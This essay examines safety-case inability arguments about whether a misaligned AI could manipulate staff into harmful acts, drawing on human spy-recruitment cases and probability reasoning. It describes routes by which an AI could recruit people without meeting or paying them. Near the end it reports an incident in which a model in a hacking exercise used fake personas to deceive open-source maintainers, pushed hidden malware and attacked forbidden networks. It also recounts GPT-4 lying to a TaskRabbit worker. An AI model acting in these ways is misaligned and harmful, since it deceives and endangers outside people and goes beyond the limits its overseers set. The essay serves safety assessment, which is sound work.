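# Where the comparison with human recruiters fails for manipulative AI systems

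## Writing the claim so that a difference can count for or against it

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that its model will not manipulate people into doing harm on its behalf. In the paper's scenario, a company uses its own newest model internally. The model is misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal its developers or users do not share, and it tries to get an employee to do something for it, such as copying its weights to an outside server. The company addresses this concern with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using this system in this setting keeps the risk acceptably low.

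Three kinds of argument can support such a case. In an inability argument, the developer shows that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried and nothing stood in its way. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but shows that safeguards around the model would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer shows that the model would not try. A spy who recruits people can meet them and pay them, and a developer might point out that its model can do neither. Both differences are about ability, so they belong in the inability argument, but whether they help depends on how the developer has written that argument.

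### Direct and indirect arguments

In a direct inability argument, evaluators put the model into scenarios close to its real deployment, get it to manipulate as well as it can, and count how often it succeeds. Dassanayake and colleagues give an example of a pass mark: 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on every task in the suite. In July 2025 they could point to many persuasion experiments, but none in which a model manipulated someone towards a misaligned goal such as disabling oversight.

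Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, have since tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The model changed participants' beliefs and behaviour, but the size of the effect varied by subject (public policy, finance or health) and by country, and they warn that results from one region may not hold in another. The behaviour they measured was a commitment in principle or of money, which is very different from breaking an employer's rules. So even good direct evidence is specific to the people tested and what they were asked to do.

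An indirect argument starts from a list of abilities that manipulation supposedly requires. Dassanayake and colleagues name three: situational awareness (the model's grasp of what it is and where it is running), strategic planning, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want). According to this argument, if the model scores low enough on one of these, a manipulation attempt would fail.

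In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), who served in the CIA and now works at the research organisation RAND, describes an intelligence officer's job as spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling agents. In other words, the officer finds someone who might be useful, judges whether they are suitable, builds a relationship with them, gets them to agree to spy and then directs their work. Someone who reasons "the model could never develop a source over months, so it could never recruit one" is making an indirect inability argument from this list of five stages.

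Dassanayake and colleagues rank indirect arguments below direct ones because an indirect argument must also assume that the list covers every way the model could succeed. They also warn that a strength can make up for a weakness. A model that is good at sensing what people want but poor at planning might still do well in a short exchange.

Developers can at least state this assumption where a reviewer will see it and can challenge it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case with a separate line for the assumption that three components make up a complete definition of situational awareness for the purpose of the case.

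Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) challenges this claim with two cases of severe harm in which nobody hid anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they provide little evidence of how likely an attack is, but one example of severe harm without stealth is enough to disprove the claim that such harm requires it.

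### What multiplying the stages proves

Suppose, though, that every stage on the list really is necessary. The model then succeeds only if it gets through all of them, and the probability of that is a product:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

No factor can be larger than 1, so the product can't be larger than its smallest factor. This is mainly why arguing from stages is appealing. If a developer has solid evidence that the model almost never gets past one stage, that evidence caps the whole product, even if the developer doesn't know how good the model is at other stages, such as spotting people or keeping them loyal.

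Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the model finds and correctly assesses a suitable person with probability 0.3, then builds a relationship with probability 0.2, gets agreement with probability 0.1, and steers the person through the act with probability 0.05. The product is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0003, or 0.03%. Even if the first three guesses were far too low, the result could not exceed 5%, the probability of the last step.

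This method can easily produce an unjustifiably small number. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the usual mistakes the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six hurdles, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had cleared four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. The probabilities for later hurdles should assume that Trump has cleared the earlier ones, which would make him a stronger candidate than Silver pictured at the start.

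The same mistake is easy to make with recruitment. The third factor is the probability that an employee who has already spent months confiding in a chatbot would agree to an improper request from it. An estimate of 0.1 may sound generous if we overlook those months. If the last two factors for such an employee are 0.4 and 0.5 (again invented), the product is 1.2%, forty times the earlier figure.

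Yudkowsky also points out that people like to give middling probabilities, so anyone can lower the final estimate by adding stages. Five stages at 50% each give about 3%. If each stage is split in two and people still say 50% for each, the estimate drops to 0.1% with no new evidence.

Yudkowsky also advises against ever reasoning like this, which seems too strong, since the formula is true. His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics working. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative paths because one path was far likelier than the rest. If he was right, that is a good defence. A developer who multiplies the probabilities of recruitment stages needs the same defence, and would have to show that full cultivation is the only path worth counting.

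### Recruits who skipped the stages

Some human agents follow a different path. Mulligan writes that many of the most valuable agents, American and foreign, began as walk-ins, who offered their services without anyone having to spot them or spend a year developing them. He adds that most walk-ins are useless or worse, among them fabricators, disturbed people and "dangles", whom a rival service sends as bait. Intelligence stations see them anyway, because turning away a good one would be too great a loss.

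*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) has data on 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Herbig could tell how their involvement began for 207 of them.

| Began spying | Volunteered | Somebody recruited them |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 (51%) | 33 (49%) |
| 1980–1989 | 47 (64%) | 27 (36%) |
| 1990–2015 | 39 (59%) | 27 (41%) |

That makes 120 volunteers out of 207. Friends and relatives recruited another 30, and foreign intelligence services recruited the other 57, so the textbook sequence can account for little more than a quarter of the cases.

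There are reasons not to rely on the exact shares. They cover only people whom the authorities identified, and clumsy volunteers may be easier to catch than well-run agents. In the 1980s, when volunteering peaked, 39% of the offenders never managed to pass anything on. People also can't volunteer to an AI by walking into an embassy, so the table doesn't estimate how many would volunteer to one. But it does show that spotting and developing are not necessary for getting a person to betray a secret, so a safety argument that assumes they are has a false premise.

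Some recruiters now also skip most of the relationship. In its 2025 yearbook, the Swedish Security Service describes "disposable agents" who take instructions through social platforms for a single act, often with nobody caring what happens to them afterwards. It links the practice to violence and sabotage that states such as Russia and Iran instigate. According to the trade outlet Nordic Defence Sector, researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency reviewed 70 European espionage cases from 2008 to 2024 and also found one-time actors alongside networks.

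### Adding up the routes

So there are several routes to the same act, and their probabilities add instead of multiplying. For three routes A, B and C:

P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

The sum is a ceiling because routes can overlap. A person who would have volunteered might also have done the job for money, and the sum counts that person twice.

The next three figures are also invented, and all are for one person in contact with the model. Full cultivation through every stage succeeds with probability 0.1%, rounded up generously from the 0.03% above. A paid one-off task succeeds with probability 1%, and the person volunteers with probability 0.5%. The total probability is then at least 1%, the probability of the most likely route, and at most 1.6%, the sum of all three. Even if the developer's work on the recruitment stages proved that the model can never cultivate anyone, the maximum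 would fall only from 1.6% to 1.5%.

An assessor can also inflate the ceiling by adding speculative routes. Twenty routes at 1% each give a ceiling of 20%, which reflects the length of the list more than anything about the model. A route belongs in the sum if someone can point to a case of it, or at least explain how it would work for this model and these people.

### A sample claim

A claim that a reviewer can test has to name the model, its affordances (what the deployment lets it do or use), the act, the target pool (the people whose cooperation would be enough), the period and the probability that the developer is willing to tolerate. Here is one, with invented details:

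> Model M, version 1, is an assistant that can exchange written messages, search the web and keep notes on past conversations. It has no payment tools. Forty people could give it access to restricted system R. Even if the model tried to get access and no safeguard stopped it, the probability that it would get any of them to grant it between 1 January and 30 June 2027 is below 1%, counting all its approaches together.

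This wording is deliberately detailed. The top claim in Google DeepMind's case was much broader. It was that a given model in a given deployment could not do severe harm, whether or not the model was misaligned. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether "model" meant the language model alone or the model with its memory and tools. They also could not tell whether the deployment covered only Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to use their own definition. The case was also meant to cover the model's immediate successors within four months, but it gave no measurable sign of when it had lapsed.

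The sample claim ends with an act, opening the system, because a person either does that or doesn't. Dassanayake and colleagues likewise recommend that tests require the participant to take one discrete step, such as giving up a password, so that success is easy to see.

A list of account holders may not cover the whole target pool. In Herbig's most recent group of offenders, 44% held no current security clearance when they began. They got what they wanted through accomplices, memory, theft, lies or papers they had kept. The forty people around system R might therefore include a contractor or a help desk worker who can reset another person's login.

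The 1% figure is far looser than the published examples, and its only advantage is that it keeps the arithmetic readable. Dassanayake and colleagues use one in a million per year for a model copying out its own weights. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* uses 1 in 40,000 in its worked case, but notes that the figure still needs justifying and that later versions of the case would probably drop the inability part.

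The claim has two versions, and a difference between an AI and a human recruiter can matter for one but hardly matter for the other.

In the inside variant, the model works in the company that runs system R. Staff bring it their problems every day, so it has a reason to talk to all of them and may well learn from ordinary work who has access to what. Most of the spotting has happened before the model does anything. Setting the first factor in the earlier product to 1 raises the result from 0.03% to 0.1%, before any allowance for the trust that daily help creates. The company can also protect itself by reading the logs and training its staff, but those are safeguards and belong in a control argument. Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's case blurred the distinction between inability and control arguments by presenting an inability argument and then relying on human oversight.

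In the outside variant, the model writes to people at a company where it has no role. This puts it at a disadvantage, because it has to find out who can open the system and its first message comes from a stranger. But the target's employer has no say over what the model can do. The model's operator decides what tools it gets, and the forty people may never know that anything has changed.

### Necessary, or only customary?

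For each thing that human recruiters have and the model lacks, an assessor should ask whether success requires it or humans just tend to use it. To find out, the assessor can look for somebody who succeeded without it, as Barrett and colleagues did for stealth.

The effect of a missing resource has to be judged separately for each route. If every route requires the resource, its absence caps the combined odds of success, and the claim becomes much stronger. If only one route requires it, that route is ruled out and the odds on the others don't change. Often the resource is merely useful, so lacking it lowers the odds on some route by an amount that would have to be measured. The fact that human recruiters nearly always use a resource is evidence about what works well for humans, but it doesn't measure how much an AI system's odds would fall without it.

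A difference can also favor the AI. Dassanayake and colleagues note that an AI can work on many employees over long periods without tiring. Such an advantage counts against the claim if it makes some route more likely, or opens one that a human recruiter would find too laborious to try.

### In the model, or in its settings?

Another question is whether the model itself lacks an ability, such as reading people well, or whether no one has connected it to a tool it would need, such as a way to send money. Someone could add that tool next month.

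*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates arguments along similar lines. An intrinsic argument rests on limits in the model itself, with sample wording that the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". A control argument rests on design and configuration, and also requires the developer to promise that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous capabilities. The scheme counts a model's trained refusals as an intrinsic limit, but they cannot support an inability claim, which assumes that the model is trying and therefore not refusing.

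Barrett and colleagues point out that a deployed system can be more capable than the bare model evaluators tested, because prompts, stored memory and tool outputs can give it knowledge of its surroundings that the model would otherwise have to work out. They also observe that developers are adding many of the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on, because customers want them. Dassanayake and colleagues ask for pass marks with a buffer to allow for tools, fine-tuning and other improvements after deployment. Limits in the model therefore also expire, typically with the next version. A limit in the settings can expire as soon as someone switches on a feature, and the claim should name that event as the point where it stops being valid.

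Payment tools show how the two questions work together. Model M has no payment tool. If the paid one-off task really requires the model to pay, that route closes, and the invented figures leave 0.1% + 0.5% = 0.6%, which is under the 1% limit as long as the model approaches only one person. Evidence is needed to show that the route closes, because people also do small favours for free. The lack of a payment tool is also entirely a matter of settings, so once the operator connects one, the ceiling returns to 1.6% with the same model and the same forty people.

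## Recruiting without meetings, with and without money

Model M cannot meet anyone in person or pay them. An assessor should consider these two limits together, because human recruiters who work at a distance often use money to make up for never meeting their recruits. If every successful recruiter had either met their recruits or paid them, a model that can do neither would be at a serious disadvantage, and the sample claim would look strong.

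### Why recruiters want to meet people

Mulligan expects AI to make face-to-face contact more valuable. Fake voices and videos are now so convincing that he thinks people should treat anything they receive electronically as "lower-trust by default". For example, a friend's plea for money is more likely to be a scam if it comes by email or phone than if the friend asks in person.

Mulligan also argues that what a speaker says depends partly on the facts and partly on what will move the listener, who can't separate the two. The better the speaker gets at tailoring his message, the less it reveals about the facts, so a sensible listener should change his mind less in response. Mulligan concludes that it may be rational to put less trust in anything other than a conversation in person.

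Both arguments are about what people ought to do, while an inability argument depends on what they actually do. Mulligan's own evidence about actual behaviour is less comforting. He notes that scams using faked media have worked on sophisticated businesses as well as on credulous people, and that AI models already rival humans at persuasion in some bounded settings. He also rejects the idea that AI text will always sound recognisably non-human. His argument is a good reason to teach the forty people around system R to be suspicious of messages, but it doesn't show that they are suspicious now.

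Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, doubts that Western services can use the internet to recruit senior officials who live in Moscow and Beijing. He agrees that trust grows best face to face, but most of his argument is about whether the recruiter can trust the target.

Any contact in those two cities is dangerous, because the Russian and Chinese services watch the internet closely. Russian law, for example, makes companies keep the content of messages for six months and the records of who contacted whom for three years. A recruiter will therefore want strong assurance that the target is worth the risk and isn't a dangle, but he can only get it through contact. Cunliffe calls this the "tradecraft paradox". A quick pitch without cultivation doesn't solve the problem. Cunliffe cites a former KGB officer, Victor Cherkashin, who wrote that such pitches put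 great psychological pressure on the target and often failed.

There is at least one exception even in China. According to Chinese state media, a foreign operative recruited a low-ranking agent known as Li online and ran him for several years through the messaging service QQ. Li got ten years in prison. Cunliffe also limits his conclusion to high-level sources in two heavily policed capitals, and accepts that the internet may help spies greatly in most other places.

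Much of the paradox doesn't apply to an AI. An intelligence service that falls for a dangle may lose an officer, months of work or another agent's life. A model has no officer to lose, although a failed approach may expose it. It may also need less assurance about its recruit. An intelligence officer has to keep checking whether an agent's secrets are genuine, but a model trying to get into system R can just try the login.

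A closely monitored company resembles Moscow in one way, because the employer may be reading what the model writes, but that monitoring belongs in a control argument.

### Spying through job sites

In less hostile places, recruiters routinely work remotely. *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, published in June 2026 by the Five Eyes security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), warns about Chinese military intelligence officers who pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms. The officers advertise online for defence or foreign policy analysts and rank the applicants by their likely access to sensitive information. They hold any interviews virtually and ask for a trial report on a subject such as international trade. Later they tell the recruit that the client needs more privileged material. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report,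 often from the account of somebody the recruit has never met.

China's foreign ministry called the allegation "entirely fabricated" in a statement to The Record, which covered the warning in *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. According to The Record, recruiters used to contact people directly on LinkedIn, but now they increasingly wait for people to answer one of their thousands of advertisements.

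These officers still use the recruitment stages: they assess people, and the Five Eyes agencies say the officers want long-term relationships. They do little spotting, since applicants identify themselves and send in a CV. They do the rest without a meeting by making it look like ordinary freelance work, in which many honest clients never meet their freelancers.

In October 2023 the head of MI5, the British domestic security service, said that Chinese spies had tried to contact more than 20,000 people in the UK online (The Independent, *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on 'epic' scale*). The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) cites German intelligence for more than 10,000 approaches in Germany and a leaked French report for 4,000 in France. According to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing, a man named Yeo, who found Americans for Chinese intelligence, said that one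 advertisement for his fake consultancy drew over 400 CVs. These figures don't show how many people went on to betray anything, so an assessor can't use them to calculate a success rate per target.

The case of Korbein Schultz, a US Army sergeant and intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance, does show how far a remote approach can go. In 2022, a supposed client from a geopolitical consulting firm found him on a freelance work site. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Korbein Schultz* (2024), the client first asked for an analysis of what the war in Ukraine could teach the US about defending Taiwan. Schultz sent a draft on 6 July and received $200. Two days later he said he wanted a long-term partnership.

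Within about four weeks of that first payment, he was sending photographs of a restricted document about a military rescue helicopter. In total, he handed over at least 92 sensitive documents for roughly $42,000, or less than $460 each. He also tried to recruit a friend with better access. In February 2023 he signed a memorandum acknowledging that he had to report anyone seeking classified information, but he continued. He pleaded guilty, and the U.S. Department of Justice reported a sentence of 84 months.

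The indictment describes no meeting. The client suggested one, at a Formula 1 race in May 2023, but by then Schultz had received ten payments totaling almost $26,000. So a trained soldier with a clearance did not need a meeting to commit a serious breach.

It's harder to say the same about money. Schultz told the client he needed to get his "other BMW back", and the client kept linking higher pay to more sensitive documents. But money may not have been the only attraction, since Schultz also said he wished he could be Jason Bourne, the film spy.

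Some recruiters who make contact remotely later arrange to meet in person. In the recruitments that FIIA studied, the Chinese side offered a free trip to China fairly early, probably to make a final judgement of the person's value. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in financial trouble, answered a LinkedIn message in 2017, travelled to China twice and was later sentenced to 20 years in prison. These cases support Cunliffe's view that recruiters value meetings as a way to assess people, but the Schultz case shows that they can sometimes recruit someone without meeting them.

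FIIA also points out that leading with money went against the best practice of the Cold War, when recruiters thought it should not be the primary motive. The change may be partly due to distance, because a stranger online can't offer much companionship at first. A small fee for a short report, though, is easy to understand, and the recruiter can pay it before the recruit has done anything wrong.

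### Sabotage to order

Other recruiters ask for much more violent acts and spend less time building a relationship. On the night of 20 March 2024, two men set fire to a warehouse in east London from which companies sent goods and aid to Ukraine. The fire caused about £1.3 million in damage and burned a few metres from flats. No Russian had to enter the country to order the attack, which the sentencing remarks in the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) trace to the Wagner Group, a Russian military contractor that the UK has banned as a terrorist organisation.

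Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer from Leicestershire, had joined a Wagner channel on the messaging app Telegram nine months earlier. An account called Privet Bot offered him money for "missions". Earl passed the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves, who recruited a friend he knew in real life, Nii Mensah. Mensah then found two more men, one of whom knew a driver. LBC reported that Earl and Reeves organised the attack without leaving their bedrooms. Apart from Earl, none of the five men convicted over the fire knew at the time why anyone wanted the warehouse burnt.

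Wagner therefore skipped nearly every stage of recruitment for the men who set the fire. It didn't find them, assess them or build a relationship with them. It had more contact with Earl. His nine months in pro-Russian channels may have partly cultivated him, but he had also come forward himself. The group's mouthpiece on Telegram had over 500,000 subscribers and carried at least eight advertisements inviting people in Europe to write to Privet Bot.

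Nobody from Wagner needed to be there, but Reeves and Mensah were friends, which probably made the request easier to accept. The remote recruiter was using trust that other people had built in person. Schultz's attempt to recruit a fellow analyst is another example. An AI that persuaded one person could benefit in the same way, so being unable to meet people limits its first recruitment more than later ones.

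The arsonists wanted to be paid, and Mensah started chasing Earl for the money soon after the fire. He and Reeves pressed Earl for weeks, but Earl's clients thought the job clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Reeves was still willing to consider more work, and asked Mensah whether he knew anyone who would carry out an explosion in Mayfair for £20,000 to £30,000. The police stopped that plan.

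So the recruiter had to promise payment to get the fire set, but didn't have to pay in full. This makes sense for a single act, because the recruit only learns afterwards whether the money will come. A recruiter who wants someone to supply documents for months, as Schultz's did, has to keep paying.

A good objection to applying this to an AI is that its promises would be less credible. Wagner is a well-known organisation with money behind it, and Earl was a drug dealer with his own cash, whereas an AI's promise would come from an unknown account or a company's software assistant. A developer would have to measure how much less credible that makes it.

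Earl's lawyer told the court that Privet Bot was a chatbot, Three FM reported. The judge referred to it only as a profile or handle. There's no good reason to attribute the fire to a machine, but Earl experienced the relationship as text from an account whose owner he had never seen.

The attack was one of many linked to Russia. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC first counted 110 Russian-linked incidents during the full-scale war in Ukraine, then added 41 in a February 2026 update, according to The Insider's *Number of Russia-linked hybrid attacks in Europe has increased sharply since mid-2025*. The number of identified perpetrators rose from 131 to 172. Many of them have criminal backgrounds, according to ICCT's *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*. The figures include failed attempts and aren't limited to people recruited over an app.

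Some of the other acts could have killed people. *The Digital Frontline*, from Security Outlines, describes fifteen suspects whom recruiters contacted individually through Telegram and promised cryptocurrency. In that case, Lithuanian police seized explosives hidden in food cans and equivalent to more than 6 kilograms of TNT. Iran also works through proxies. techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update* summarises an October 2025 speech in which the head of MI5 said the service had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal Iran-backed plots in a year.

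These cases are weaker evidence for the sample claim than they look. Almost anyone can set fire to a building, so a recruiter who fails with one person can try another. But only forty people can open system R, and they probably have more to lose than the men in the London case, who were all under 25. Schultz is the closer comparison, because he was valuable for what his job let him access.

### What money an AI can command

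Operators already give AI systems money to spend. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs described in June 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and could pay Andon Labs staff an hourly fee for physical work such as restocking. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a standard that lets AI agents complete purchases, and Google announced its own payment protocol.

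Hiring a stranger is not much harder than buying something. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the browser for GPT-4, so the test did not show that the model could act independently. In February 2026, a site called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents book people directly for physical tasks.

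Mulligan mentions a similar possibility in a footnote. If an AI surveillance system needed someone to take a photograph or inspect a piece of rubbish, it could advertise the job to people nearby and pay a small fee. Whoever takes the job needs no loyalty to the client and may never wonder what the job is for.

The helpers in Project Vend and the TaskRabbit test did harmless jobs, so we learn little from them about whether they would have broken a rule. But an AI with money can pay people to do physical tasks for it. A developer who argues that a model can't do something because it can't be physically present also has to show that it can't hire someone who can be.

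A spending limit alone may not stop an agent from bribing people, because the sums in the human cases are low. Schultz's first payment was $200, and the Five Eyes agencies describe reports that sell for a few hundred dollars. A company that lets an agent buy software or computing time may well allow it more than that. A limit can still help if the operator also restricts whom the agent may pay, since a budget that can only go to three approved suppliers is of little use for bribing an engineer.

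A model might also get money for itself by earning it, asking for it or stealing it. This is a separate problem, because the budget set by its operator would no longer determine how much money it has.

Early evidence suggested that AI systems were bad at earning money. In the first phase of Project Vend, the Claude model gave away discounts, sold some goods below cost and lost money. A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools and largely ended the losses. The first result was out of date within six months, so it was not a lasting limit.

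AI systems got money sooner by asking for it. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the organisation Sage, a group of agents raised about $2,000 for charity in spring 2025. In 2024, after a public exchange with Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, more than Schultz earned from spying.

Novelty helped a lot in both examples. The donors knew they were dealing with an AI, and that was part of the fun. People also ran the accounts and decided what the agents could do. So these cases show that people will give money at an AI's request, but not that a model could secretly raise funds and spend them on a recruit.

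The sample claim's wording, "no payment tools", is therefore too narrow. Model M might have no wallet and still draft purchase orders that a manager approves without much thought, or persuade a third person to pay. The claim would be stronger if it were reworded to "the model can neither make nor start a payment" and included the approval rights that the company has given the model. It would still cover only the money that the operator grants.

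### Helping an AI for nothing

Intelligence officers traditionally list four motives: money, ideology, compromise (meaning blackmail) and ego. Only the first needs a budget.

The best documented case of an insider acting for a model without pay is from 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He published a transcript of conversations with it and brought in a lawyer to represent it, saying that LaMDA had asked for one. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later fired him.

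Lemoine had inside access and broke his employer's rules on LaMDA's behalf, without being paid or recruited by a human. Nothing suggests that LaMDA had a plan, Lemoine didn't open a restricted system for it, and he was one of a great many people who had used such models. His case is still a counterexample to any safety argument that assumes this can't happen, and LaMDA was far less capable than the models of 2026.

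Lemoine acted out of belief, and Mulligan thinks belief could matter a great deal among people who work on AI. He writes that many potential sources are conflicted about their work, and that some care much more about the danger AI may pose to humanity than about rivalry with China. He advises case officers to take that seriously. But a misaligned model could exploit the same doubts in the kind of company that Dassanayake and colleagues describe. An employee who thinks management is reckless, or that it treats its models badly, may feel that he is doing the right thing by helping the model.

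Attachment is more common. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some describing the model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, users campaigned again, with petitions and the slogan "keep4o".

These users wanted a product back, and they used ordinary legal means. GPT-4o didn't have to organise them. A signature isn't necessarily a sign that someone would commit a crime for a chatbot, but the campaign does show that some people will put unpaid effort into keeping a model running, which could be one of a misaligned model's goals. Such attachment builds up over repeated conversations and depends more on time and memory than on money.

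People will also help because the request is interesting. In June 2025, agents in the AI Village organised a story reading in a San Francisco park. About two dozen people came, and a volunteer helped run it on the day. As with the charity appeal, everybody knew that AIs were behind it and nobody had to break a rule. The agents still got people to a particular place at a particular time, though they couldn't go there themselves.

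Recruiters can also promise a later reward. Schultz's client told him that he could become a "senior partner" with a "big signing bonus", and the London arsonists worked for a fee that was apparently never paid in full. A model could offer a reward that depends on its own future success. Someone who expects AI systems to become very powerful might take such an offer more seriously than most people. This mechanism is plausible but much more speculative than belief or attachment, for which there are real cases, so an assessor should give it a correspondingly small number.

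### The 1% claim without a wallet

The lack of meetings gives little support to the sample claim in the inside variant. Staff already deal with Model M in writing every day and don't expect to meet it. The act also happens on a computer, so nobody has to hand anything over. Mulligan's default distrust applies much more to a stranger's message than to a tool the company has installed.

In the outside variant, the lack of a meeting should make recruitment less likely, because the model is a stranger and cold pitches often fail even for professionals. Recruitment is still possible, since Schultz's recruiter also began as a stranger on a website. How the model might make itself look credible is a question of identity.

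The lack of money is more useful to the developer, though less than it first seemed. With the invented figures, ruling out the 1% paid route left a ceiling of 0.6% for one person, with 0.1% from full cultivation and 0.5% from volunteering. But the London fire is a reason to doubt that lacking a payment tool rules out the paid route. If an empty promise of payment works a fifth as well as real payment, the route still adds 0.2%, and the ceiling is 0.8%. If it works half as well, the ceiling is 1.1%, and the argument no longer supports the claim.

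The break-even point is 40%, because 0.1% + 0.4% + 0.5% is exactly 1%. The developer would have to show that promises from Model M are less than 40% as effective as money, for these people and this act. Saying "it has no wallet" doesn't establish this, but an experiment could test it.

Even if promises were worthless, volunteering would make up 0.5 of the remaining 0.6 percentage points. The lack of meetings and money does little to reduce that figure. Lemoine needed neither, and a company that builds AI may employ more people with his sort of motive than most companies do. If the true figure for volunteers were 1% instead of 0.5%, volunteering alone would make the claim false, however little money the model had.

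## Earning trust without an identity that can be checked

In the outside variant of the sample claim, Model M writes to people who have never heard of it. It can use any name, but anyone who checks that name will usually find nothing to support it. Human recruiters who use false names have the same problem, and intelligence services work hard to solve it.

### What a cover is for

In January 1980, the CIA got six American diplomats out of Tehran by passing them off as a Canadian film crew looking for locations. It had set up a production company with an office in Hollywood and advertisements in the trade press. If an Iranian official had called to ask about the film, someone at the office would have confirmed that it was real.

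A cover like that survives a background check. It also lets other people vouch for the recruiter, and they are believed because they risk their own reputations. It makes the recruiter's promises easier to believe too. Someone thinking of betraying an employer will want to know whether they will be paid and whether anyone will help if things go wrong. An officer with a government behind him can reassure them credibly in a way that an account created last week can't.

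An AI's invented persona usually has no office, former boss or government for a target to check. This should put off a careful target, but many aren't careful. More than 400 people sent their CVs to Yeo's fake consultancy. Privet Bot didn't pretend to be anyone in particular, although Dylan Earl knew Wagner was behind it.

An applicant can deceive even a careful employer about who they are. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. The applicant had passed four video interviews, and the background check found no problems because the identity belonged to a real person. The fraud required a human on camera, so a model that can only write messages could not have carried it out alone.

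### The July 2026 incident

The best test so far of an AI without a cover happened by accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks it uses for hacking exercises. Each model had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* records 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

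In ten of the runs, a model went beyond the exercise and took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of them belonged to one long effort by one agent, so 19 is a poor guide to how often this happens. The share of runs affected is a better guide, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts it at nine of 43 for Mythos 5, or about one in five.

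Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) recounts that Mythos 5 began its long effort with permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed a test machine contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and decided to plant malware in a project there, expecting the machine to download it. The project belonged to people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

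Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It opened an account under an invented name, proposed a change that contained hidden malware, and emailed the maintainers as if it were human. An outside developer then ran some of the model's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious.

Mythos 5 responded by creating a second persona to vouch for the first. It also rewrote the history of its code, called the malware an accident and timed its endorsements to look independent, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it tried to put the malicious code back while appearing to fix the problem. The maintainer refused the change, but Mythos 5 kept pressing for approval until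 it used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process in the run. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had never seen it or any other model try this kind of manipulation on real people, in earlier incidents or internal tests.

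AISI's own choices made the incident more likely. It had left the internet open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Some tasks were also faulty because their instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with this fault, the model tried to attack the forbidden network anyway, according to XenoSpectrum. A nearly impossible task may push a model towards stranger solutions, but AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

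The missing filters don't make the incident less relevant to an inability argument, which sets safeguards aside anyway.

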